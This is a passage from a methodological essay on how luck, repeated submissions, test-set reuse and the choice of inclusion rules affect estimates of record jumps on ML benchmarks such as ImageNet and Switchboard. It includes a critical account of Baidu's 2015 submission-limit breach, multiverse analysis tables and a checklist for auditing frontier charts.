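The size of the test set usually affects the best score more than the number of systems does. In Møllersen and Holsbø's simulations, every system has a true accuracy of 90%. On 3,000 test examples, the best of 100 systems scores 91.4% on average and the best of 5,000 scores 92.0%. With 1,000 systems, shrinking the test from 10,000 examples to 1,000 raises the expected best score from 91.0% to 92.9%.

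Real systems benefit less from luck because they tend to fail on the same images. If the results of any two systems have correlation ρ, the expected luck is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Møllersen and Holsbø estimate a correlation of 0.36 for leading ImageNet models, based on how often the models agree. That would reduce the expected luck for 20 systems on ILSVRC from 0.22 points to 0.17. Real systems also differ in quality, and the weak ones have little chance of winning by luck. Allowing for both effects reduced the bias in the simulation with 1,000 systems and 3,000 examples from 1.7 points to about 1.0.

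A lucky record can also keep a better system off the frontier. In the same simulation, Møllersen and Holsbø added a system whose true accuracy was about one point higher than that of the others. It had only a 10% chance of matching the expected best score of the 1,000 worse systems. So systems may still be improving during a flat stretch that follows a lucky record.

### Which records could be luck?

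An improvement has sampling error from both scores. If the old and new systems have error rates p₁ and p₂ on test sets of n₁ and n₂ images, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

The next table applies this to some of the records on the image benchmarks.

| New record | Improvement (points) | Standard error of the difference | Improvement in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
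| ILSVRC, 2011 winner (28.2% to 25.8%) | 2.4 | 0.18 | 13 |
| ILSVRC, AlexNet (25.8% to 16.4%) | 9.4 | 0.18 | 52 |
| CIFAR-10, February 2011 (20.40% to 19.51%) | 0.89 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, mid-2011 (19.51% to 18.50%) | 1.01 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, February 2012 (18.50% to 11.21%) | 7.29 | 0.50 | 15 |
| MNIST, February 2012 (0.27% to 0.23%) | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.6 |

AlexNet's record can't be luck. Even if AlexNet had been the luckiest of 20 equally good systems, luck would explain only about 0.2 points of its 9.4-point improvement. The large CIFAR-10 improvement of February 2012 can't be luck either. But the two smaller CIFAR-10 records before it could be partly noise, and the MNIST record could easily be entirely noise.

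The formula is too conservative when both systems label the same images, as they do on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. If the systems fail on mostly the same images, the difference between their scores is more reliable than either score. A better test uses only the images that exactly one system labeled correctly, but papers rarely include the image-by-image results it requires.

For speech, the formula can understate the uncertainty. Microsoft's deep network beat the group's older system by 1.0 point on the Switchboard part of Hub5'00, or 2.8 standard errors if every word is an independent trial. But the test has only about 40 speakers, and one who mumbles can cause many errors. Both systems transcribed the same recordings, which makes the comparison more reliable, but without the transcripts it's hard to tell whether the improvement was due to chance.

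Luck affects AlexNet's excess years more than its score. The estimate of 2.9 excess years in the contest series has a 95% interval of roughly 2.3 to 3.7 from sampling error alone. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 2010 and 2011 scores, which determine the earlier pace of progress. The interval doesn't include the effect of changing the categories.

### More attempts, more records

Records keep appearing even if nothing improves. *Extremes and Records* (2019) gives the standard result: *Extremes and Records* shows that among equally good, independent attempts, the nth has a 1/n chance of beating all the earlier ones. The expected number of records after N attempts is therefore

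1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

Luck alone produces an average of 3.6 records in twenty attempts, counting the first attempt as a record. New records become rarer if the number of attempts per year is constant. If the total number of attempts doubles every year, however, luck adds about 0.7 records a year.

ILSVRC attracted more teams after AlexNet. It had a total of 21 teams in its first three years, then 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014, when they submitted 123 entries. Having more teams improves the best score by chance, but only slightly because the test set is so large. Going from 6 equally good teams to 36 would improve the expected best score by about 0.1 points.

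Teams differ in ability, so a larger field is more likely to include an exceptional one. Russakovsky and colleagues list classification scores for 18 teams in 2013. One had an error of 82%, and the other 17 ranged from 11.7% to 26.2%. If only six of those 17 had entered, chosen at random, the best error would have been 12.9% on average. Higher participation could account for about 1.2 points of the 4.7-point improvement that year. This estimate is rough because teams don't decide at random whether to enter.

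Those 1.2 points are a real improvement in the best available system, unlike a gain from sampling luck. They still affect how the frontier should be interpreted, because they may reflect more people trying rather than faster progress by each team. A larger number of entrants can't explain AlexNet's own jump, since only six teams took part in 2012, compared with 11 in 2010.

### Baidu's 200 submissions

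One team can also make many attempts at a record. The 12 May 2015 version of the preprint *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan et al., 2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.58% for Baidu's system, lower than Google's 4.82% and Microsoft's 4.94%. Two days later, the ILSVRC organisers noticed irregularities on their test server. According to ImageNet, the Baidu team made at least 200 submissions, including more than 40 in five days in March.

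Ren Wu, who led the team, apologised to the ILSVRC community for what he called a mistake. The authors withdrew the *Deep Image* preprint, citing "a mistake related to ImageNet server submission". Baidu dismissed Wu after an internal inquiry. AIwire (2015) reported that he denied cheating and said "We didn't break any rules". But ImageNet had quoted the weekly submission limit posted on the test server's page.

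At an error rate of 4.58%, the standard error is 0.066 points. The best of 200 equally good, independent submissions would be expected to beat its true error rate by about 0.18 points by chance, which is most of Baidu's 0.24-point lead over Google. The roughly 48 submissions that the rules allowed would have given an expected gain of 0.15 points, so the extra ones would have added about 0.03. Baidu's submissions were probably similar to one another, which would make these gains smaller. These estimates exclude anything the team may have gained by using test scores to guide its research, which outsiders can't calculate.

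### Does reusing a test set spoil it?

Researchers can also tune to a public test set over many years without breaking any rules. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked for this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If newer models had gained mainly by tuning to the old images, their advantage should have shrunk.

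Recht and colleagues attribute most of the drop to slightly harder images. They can't rule out that tuning had inflated all the scores by a similar amount, but this would have little effect on the differences between records.

On the new images, AlexNet's top-1 accuracy fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and an older system based on Fisher vectors fell from 35.1% to 24.1%. AlexNet's lead therefore shrank only slightly, from 21.4 points to 19.9. The lead is too large on both tests, because the older system was the team's own reconstruction and performed much worse than the published versions.

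Other evidence is also fairly reassuring. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a 2019 study of more than 100 contests on Kaggle, a competition website, which found little sign of substantial tuning to the test. However, Møllersen and Holsbø say that several of that study's analyses do indicate such tuning. The 2026 paper also cites work showing that tests with many categories are harder to exploit, which should help ILSVRC because it has 1,000 categories.

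Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to measure how much tuning on the test set raises accuracy. For each type of model, they tried 30 combinations of settings and chose the best using either validation data or the test set. Choosing on the test set raised accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a language benchmark with far fewer examples.

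Fregonara and colleagues found that the rankings barely changed when every model was treated the same way. But when they tuned one model on the test set and its competitors on validation data, 18 of the 40 models moved up. A frontier can easily mix results tuned on test sets with results tuned on validation data. For instance, Faria and colleagues quote the developers of the 4.3% Switchboard record as saying they had optimised settings on the test set.

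Chance records are more likely on very small tests. ARC Prize, which runs a contest based on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). For a system that solves half the tasks, the standard error is 5 points. The highest score among 10,000 independent systems of that ability would be about 19 points too high. Real submissions are far from independent, so the actual bias must be smaller, but even a fraction of 19 points could create a false jump in the frontier.

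### A minimum margin

A simple protection is to count a result as a new record only if it beats the old one by a minimum margin. The Ladder, a leaderboard design by Blum and Hardt, updates the best score only after a sufficiently large improvement, which also gives developers less information to tune on.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that the protection weakens when a benchmark has several scores that people can weight differently. Many more submissions can then be the best under some weighting, and each of these reveals something about the test. In deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks, a system that came first on the reused test failed to come first on fresh questions in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when the leaderboard revealed only new records on one overall score. The paper does not establish how often this happens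 in ordinary development, but an analyst should still choose the metric before looking for records.

For a performance frontier, three standard errors is a reasonable margin:

margin = 3 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

A system that is only as good as the old record has about a 0.13% chance of beating it by this much. With 37 such systems, the chance that at least one sets a false record is at most about 5%.

| Benchmark | Approximate error | Test images | Minimum margin (points) |
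|---|---|---|---|
| ILSVRC, 2012 | 16% | 100,000 | 0.5 |
| ILSVRC, early 2015 | 5% | 100,000 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16% | 10,000 | 1.6 |
| MNIST | 0.3% | 10,000 | 0.23 |

The analyst should compare each result with the last record that passed, so that small improvements can add up. On CIFAR-10, the February 2011 record of 19.51% then drops out, but the next record, 18.50%, remains because it is 1.9 points better than the earlier 20.40%. On MNIST, only the records of 0.56% in 2002 and 0.27% in 2011 remain, and the 2012 record drops out. All the ILSVRC winners from 2010 to 2014 pass easily.

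However, requiring a margin delays recognizing real improvements smaller than that margin. The main frontier should therefore keep every strict record but mark those within the margin as provisional, and a second curve should leave them out. The results table also needs columns for test set size and, where known, the number of submissions the team made.

Researchers can also correct the best score for luck. Møllersen and Holsbø use a method called James–Stein shrinkage, which pulls all the scores towards a common value. They choose this value so that simulated contests between systems with the corrected scores produce, on average, the observed winning score. In a Kaggle contest with 3,558 teams, this lowered the estimated accuracy of the best system from 91.2% to 90.5%. About a quarter of the teams had scored above 90.5%.

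This correction can badly underestimate an exceptional system. In a contest to identify diseases of cassava leaves, the winner scored 91.3% and the runner-up 90.4%. Møllersen and Holsbø concluded that luck was an unlikely explanation for the winning score, yet shrinkage would have reduced it to 89.4%. AlexNet was even further ahead of its competitors, so shrinking its score would remove real progress. Corrected scores can help check a close record, but the frontier should use the scores that systems achieved.

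## Building the frontier under different combinations of rules

Changing two inclusion rules together can have a different effect from changing each separately. An analyst should therefore build the frontier once for each sensible combination of rules and report how the break varies.

### Multiverse analysis

Psychologists call this method a multiverse analysis. Steegen et al. (2016) introduced it by reanalysing two studies that had linked women's fertility across the menstrual cycle to their religious and political views. The original researchers had made several fairly arbitrary decisions, such as which days to count as fertile and whether to count a woman dating one partner as single. For the first study, the reasonable options made 180 combinations. Steegen et al. dropped 60 inconsistent ones, such as those that used a woman's reported cycle length to decide whether to exclude her but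 her calculated cycle length to estimate her next period. Only 7 of the remaining 120 gave a statistically significant effect on religiosity, and the original study had reported one of them.

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposed a similar method, which shows in one chart the results of all combinations that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant. With frontiers, combinations are often redundant because many rules make no difference on a particular test. For instance, allowing preprints doesn't change the top-5 frontier on the ILSVRC-2010 test set, so listing that frontier both with and without preprints would count one result twice.

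### The procedure

1. Write down the question, the benchmark, the inclusion rules and the options for each rule before plotting anything. Define the break too, for example as the 2012 record with the most excess years.
2. Tag every result with the properties that the rules use.
3. List all the combinations of options. Cross out those that are contradictory, redundant or impossible to build, and note the reason for each.
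4. For each remaining combination, filter the results and rebuild the frontier.
5. Calculate the date and size of the break.
6. Compare pairs of frontiers that differ in only one rule to see which rules matter.

Writing the rules first makes it harder to choose a rule for the striking chart it produces. This protects little in the case of the 2012 break, because anyone who studies it already knows roughly how well AlexNet did. Steegen et al. also point out that an analysis with rules chosen in advance still shows the result of only one combination. Most of the protection therefore comes from building frontiers under the other combinations.

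The number of combinations grows quickly. For ImageNet, an analyst might consider three series: contest winners, top-5 error on the 2010 test set and top-1 error on the same set. Each series can include or exclude ensembles, outside data and preprints, and can use either of two levels of date precision and any of three scales, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 144 combinations.

Most combinations of rules are redundant or impossible to build. Outside data affects only the contest series, and preprints affect only top-1 error. A full set of single-model scores is available only for top-5 error on the 2010 test set. That leaves six different sets of records, or 36 combinations once dates and scales are included.

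### The contest series

In the contest series, the 2010 and 2011 records are always 28.2% and 25.8%. The next table shows the excess years for three possible 2012 scores. Using 18.2% breaks the rules, but it is a common way to remove the effect of AlexNet's ensemble.

| AlexNet's score | Dates | Raw | Logarithmic | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.4%, supplied data | Calendar years | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
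| | Exact days | 3.5 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| 15.3%, outside data allowed | Calendar years | 3.4 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| | Exact days | 4.0 | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| 18.2%, one network | Calendar years | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| | Exact days | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

Counting in calendar years gives an excess of about 2 to 7 years, and the 16.4% row matches AI Impacts' original calculation. Counting in exact days raises every figure, mainly because it lengthens the gap between the first two contests. The exact-day figures for 18.2% use 3 December 2012 because that score was released with the paper rather than with the contest results.

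Dating the contests by their workshops, which ImageNet's contest pages also list, gives almost the same raw excess for 16.4%, 3.6 years.

Rounding limits the precision of all these figures. ImageNet lists AlexNet's error as 16.422% and the 2010 winner's as 28.191%, but if the 2011 score is known only as 25.8%, the true value could be between 25.75% and 25.85%. That rounding alone means the calendar-year excess on the reciprocal scale could be between 5.6 and 5.9 years, so a second decimal place would be meaningless.

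### The fixed test set

On the 2010 test set, the exact gaps between the contest winner, Sánchez and Perronnin's 2011 result and AlexNet are 0.797 and 1.454 years.

Without the dropout preprint, the top-1 records are 47.2%, 45.7% and 37.5%. The full calculation on the raw scale is:

earlier rate = (47.2 − 45.7) ÷ 0.797 = 1.88 points a year

jump = 45.7 − 37.5 = 8.2 points

excess = 8.2 ÷ 1.88 − 1.454 = 2.9 years

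For the logarithmic or reciprocal scale, the analyst converts the three scores first and then follows the same steps.

| Rule | Records | Date of last record | Raw | Logarithmic | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5, ensembles allowed | 28.2%, 25.7%, 17.0% | 3 December 2012 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Top-5, single models only | 34.6%, 32.1%, 17.0% | 3 December 2012 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 8.4 |
| Top-1, no preprints | 47.2%, 45.7%, 37.5% | 3 December 2012 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
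| Top-1 with preprints, first step | 47.2%, 45.7%, 42.4% | 3 July 2012 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Top-1 with preprints, second step | 42.4%, then 37.5% | 3 December 2012 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

In the rows that include the preprint by Hinton and colleagues, both steps use the pace from before the preprint, so they add up to the single top-1 break.

Top-1 error gives a larger break than top-5 error partly because the older methods had improved by only 1.5 points. Changing the 2010 score by 0.1 points would move the raw result by about 0.3 years. The date of that score is also slightly uncertain, because the results page ImageNet released on 3 September 2010 lists top-5 and hierarchical errors but not top-1. If the top-1 score first became public in the organisers' slides on 16 September, the excess would be 2.7 years instead of 2.9.

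The single-model row is the least certain. Its 34.6% comes from a 2010 entry by the winning team that used one method of encoding image features instead of two. The team's slides give a less precise "about 35%". The entry still used two types of features and may have combined two classifiers, so it may not be a single model. If the Xerox runner-up's 33.6% counts as a single-model score, the excess is 6.3 years on the raw scale and 13.9 years on the reciprocal scale, and only the second is above AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

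### Combinations that don't make sense

Two rules can each be reasonable and still make no sense together. Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, therefore recommend judging whole combinations. Their test is whether a researcher could defend the combination to peer reviewers if it were the only analysis in the paper. These four would fail, although each produces a believable number:

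| Combination | Raw | Reciprocal | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembles until 2011, then one network (28.2%, 25.8%, 18.2%) | 2.5 | 4.5 | The ensemble rule changes at the break, and 18.2% is a validation score |
| Single models until 2011, then an ensemble (34.6%, 32.1%, about 15.2%) | 4.0 | 10.9 | The ensemble rule changes at the break, and 15.2% is an estimate |
| Contest scores until 2011, then the 2010 test set (28.2%, 25.8%, 17.0%) | 3.1 | 5.9 | The test set changes at the break |
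| The 2010 test set, dated by submission deadline (28.2%, 25.7%, 17.0%) | −0.9 | −0.4 | AlexNet's 17.0% is probably newer than the June deadline |

The ensemble in the second row raises the excess to more than ten years on the reciprocal scale. When both sides use single models, the excess is 8.4 years.

A frontier can consistently include both ensembles and single models. The top-5 frontier on the 2010 test set allows ensembles in every year. Its first two records are combined systems, and the third, AlexNet, is a single network only because nobody published an ensemble score for that test. AlexNet's single-network score of 18.2% in the contest series is different, because AlexNet's own ensemble scored better there and only a rule against ensembles could exclude the ensemble's score.

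### Switchboard with restricted and open training

The speech table needs fewer rows because the main choice is whether to restrict training. The restricted rule allows only 309 hours of training speech and a single pass without adapting to the speaker, while the open rule has no limits.

| Test | Rule | Best older score | Deep network, 2011 | Improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub5'00, Switchboard part | Restricted | 23.6% | 16.1% | 7.5 |
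| | Open | 17.1% | 16.1% | 1.0 |
| RT03S, Fisher part | Restricted | 27.4% | 18.5% | 8.9 |
| | Open | 17.9% | 18.5% | No record |
| RT03S, Switchboard part | Restricted | 37.6% | 27.5% | 10.1 |
| | Open | 25.2% | 27.5% | No record |

The largest improvement under the restricted rule, 10.1 points, comes from a test where the deep network set no record under the open rule.

The restricted improvements can't be converted into excess years. In each restricted row, Yu and colleagues trained both systems for the same experiment, so the difference is a gap between two methods at one time, with no earlier trend to compare it to. The comparison is still useful for studying the method. In further experiments, a network with one hidden layer and the same number of parameters had a word error rate five points higher, which suggests that depth was important.

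Under the open rule, Hub5'00 has an earlier result, Cambridge University's 19.3% from 2000, but Yu and colleagues give no date for Microsoft's 17.1%. If Microsoft's system dates from 2005, the older methods improved by 0.44 points a year, and the deep network arrived 3.7 years later than expected at that pace. If it dates from 2010, they improved by 0.22 points a year, and the deep network arrived 3.5 years earlier than expected. Because the range is so wide, it's better to report the improvement in points and leave the excess blank.

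### Which choices matter most

The next table starts from a main frontier for ImageNet and changes one rule at a time. The main frontier uses top-5 error on the 2010 test set, allows ensembles and preprints, and dates each score by the day it became public. All figures except the one labelled reciprocal use the raw scale.

| Change to the main frontier | Excess years | Date of the break |
|---|---|---|
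| None | 1.3 | 3 December 2012 |
| Contest winners instead of the 2010 test set | 3.5 | 13 October 2012 |
| Single models only | about 3.4 | No change |
| Reciprocal scale | 3.1 | No change |
| Top-1 error | 2.9 in two steps | 3 December 2012, after a smaller step on 3 July |
| Calendar years | 2.5 | 2012 |
| Deadlines for final versions of papers | 0.5 | 9 November 2012 |
| AlexNet's score from the abstract page | 0.7 | No change |
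| No preprints | 1.3 | No change |

Across both fields, the restriction on training has the largest effect on the size of the improvement. It changes the speech improvement from 7.5 points to 1.0 on one test and determines whether two other tests have a record at all. For ImageNet, the choices that matter most are the series, the ensemble rule and the scale, in that order. Allowing outside data matters less, adding half a year to the raw excess in the contest series.

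The order is different for the date of the break:

1. **Which publication dates the speech result.** Using the November 2012 survey instead of the original 2011 paper makes the result at least ten months late.
2. **Whether preprints count.** On top-1 error, they put the first step five months before AlexNet's paper.
3. **Contest or paper.** AlexNet's contest scores came out about seven weeks before its score on the 2010 test set.

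The choice of scale can't change which results are records, or their dates, because converting the scores keeps them in the same order. It does have a large effect on the size of the break.

Choosing another benchmark can move the date further than changing any of these rules. CIFAR-10 had its large drop in February 2012, while the jump in object detection came in November 2013 at the earliest.

Changing one rule at a time can miss interactions between rules. Replacing calendar years with exact days lowers AlexNet's excess on the top-5 frontier by 1.2 to 1.6 years, depending on the scale, but raises it in the contest series by 0.6 to 1.0 years. Because these effects partly cancel, the average excess over both series and all three scales falls only from 3.9 to 3.6 years, which understates how much dating matters in each series.

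### Reporting a spread of answers

Averaging across all the combinations, or counting how many show a large break, treats every combination as equally good. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) show in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* how misleading this can be. They simulated data on 300 people in which inflammation had a true effect of 0.20 on depression, then analysed the data in 1,216 ways. The median estimate was 0.01, because badly justified analyses outnumbered the good ones. After judging each decision on its merits, they kept only two sets of six analyses.

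They divide decisions into three types, which also work for inclusion rules:

- **The options are practically equivalent.** Contest deadlines and results announcements are an example. The analyst can choose either and mention that the other gives the same answer.
- **One option is clearly better.** Exact days are better than calendar years, and the score in a paper's results table is better than a conflicting one on its abstract page. The worse option can show how much an error would matter, but it doesn't belong in the main range.
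- **Nobody knows which option is better.** With only two earlier records, the choice between the logarithmic and reciprocal scales is of this type. The analyst should show both results separately.

Del Giudice and Gangestad also warn against mixing analyses that measure different things. A frontier restricted to the supplied data measures something different from one that allows outside data, so averaging the two would not give a valid estimate of either. Related frontiers also aren't independent evidence. The two contest frontiers share their 2010 and 2011 scores, so an error in either score would affect both frontiers.

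Judging the options could let an analyst exclude inconvenient results, so Del Giudice and Gangestad say that researchers must justify each judgement with evidence or theory. For a frontier, the analyst can also publish the excluded combinations with their results, as in the table of incoherent combinations above. Readers who disagree with an exclusion can then see how much it affects the frontier.

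A good report gives the main frontier first, then the alternatives with the reason for each. For ImageNet, it might read:

In December 2012, AlexNet's top-5 error on the ILSVRC-2010 test set was 1.3 to 3.1 years ahead of the earlier trend, depending on the scale. The lead in top-1 error was 2.9 to 4.0 years, and about a quarter of it came from a preprint in July. Based on contest results, the lead was 3.5 to 6.7 years in October, but the contest's categories changed between years. Each estimate depends on only two earlier records.

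### Checking someone else's frontier

Many mistakes are visible in a finished chart or its data table. None of the following symptoms proves a mistake, but each is a reason to check the original results. The most important records to check are those just before the break.

| Symptom | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The line gets worse at some point | The chart shows each year's best score instead of the best so far | Rebuild the running best from the full list |
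| An early score is almost perfect, or equals random guessing | A fraction entered as a percentage, or a metric with the wrong direction | The units and direction in the original source |
| Every point falls on 1 January or the first of a month | Rounded or placeholder dates | Recalculate the break with exact dates |
| The steepest drop comes where the source or test version changes | Two series joined together | Draw each series separately |
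| A long flat stretch before the break has few other results near it | Missing older results | The comparison tables and references in the record papers |
| The old record and the new one come from the same experiment | The old "record" is only a baseline | The best earlier scores from any laboratory |
| AlexNet appears at 15.3% on a chart labelled "supplied data only" | A result that breaks the chart's own rule | The training data for every record |
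| The systems before the break are ensembles and the one after it is a single network | An ensemble rule applied to one side only | Whether the same team published a better ensemble score on that test |
| Records come unusually close together just after preprints appear | Conference dates before the change and preprint dates after it | Redraw the frontier with conference dates throughout |
| A record beats the previous one by only a few test images | Luck | The minimum margin for a test of that size |
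| A record has no named system or no surviving paper | A withdrawn result | Remove it and rebuild the frontier |
| The report gives one figure for excess years, with no scale or range | Only one combination tried, or only one reported | Recalculate with another scale and the next most plausible rule |
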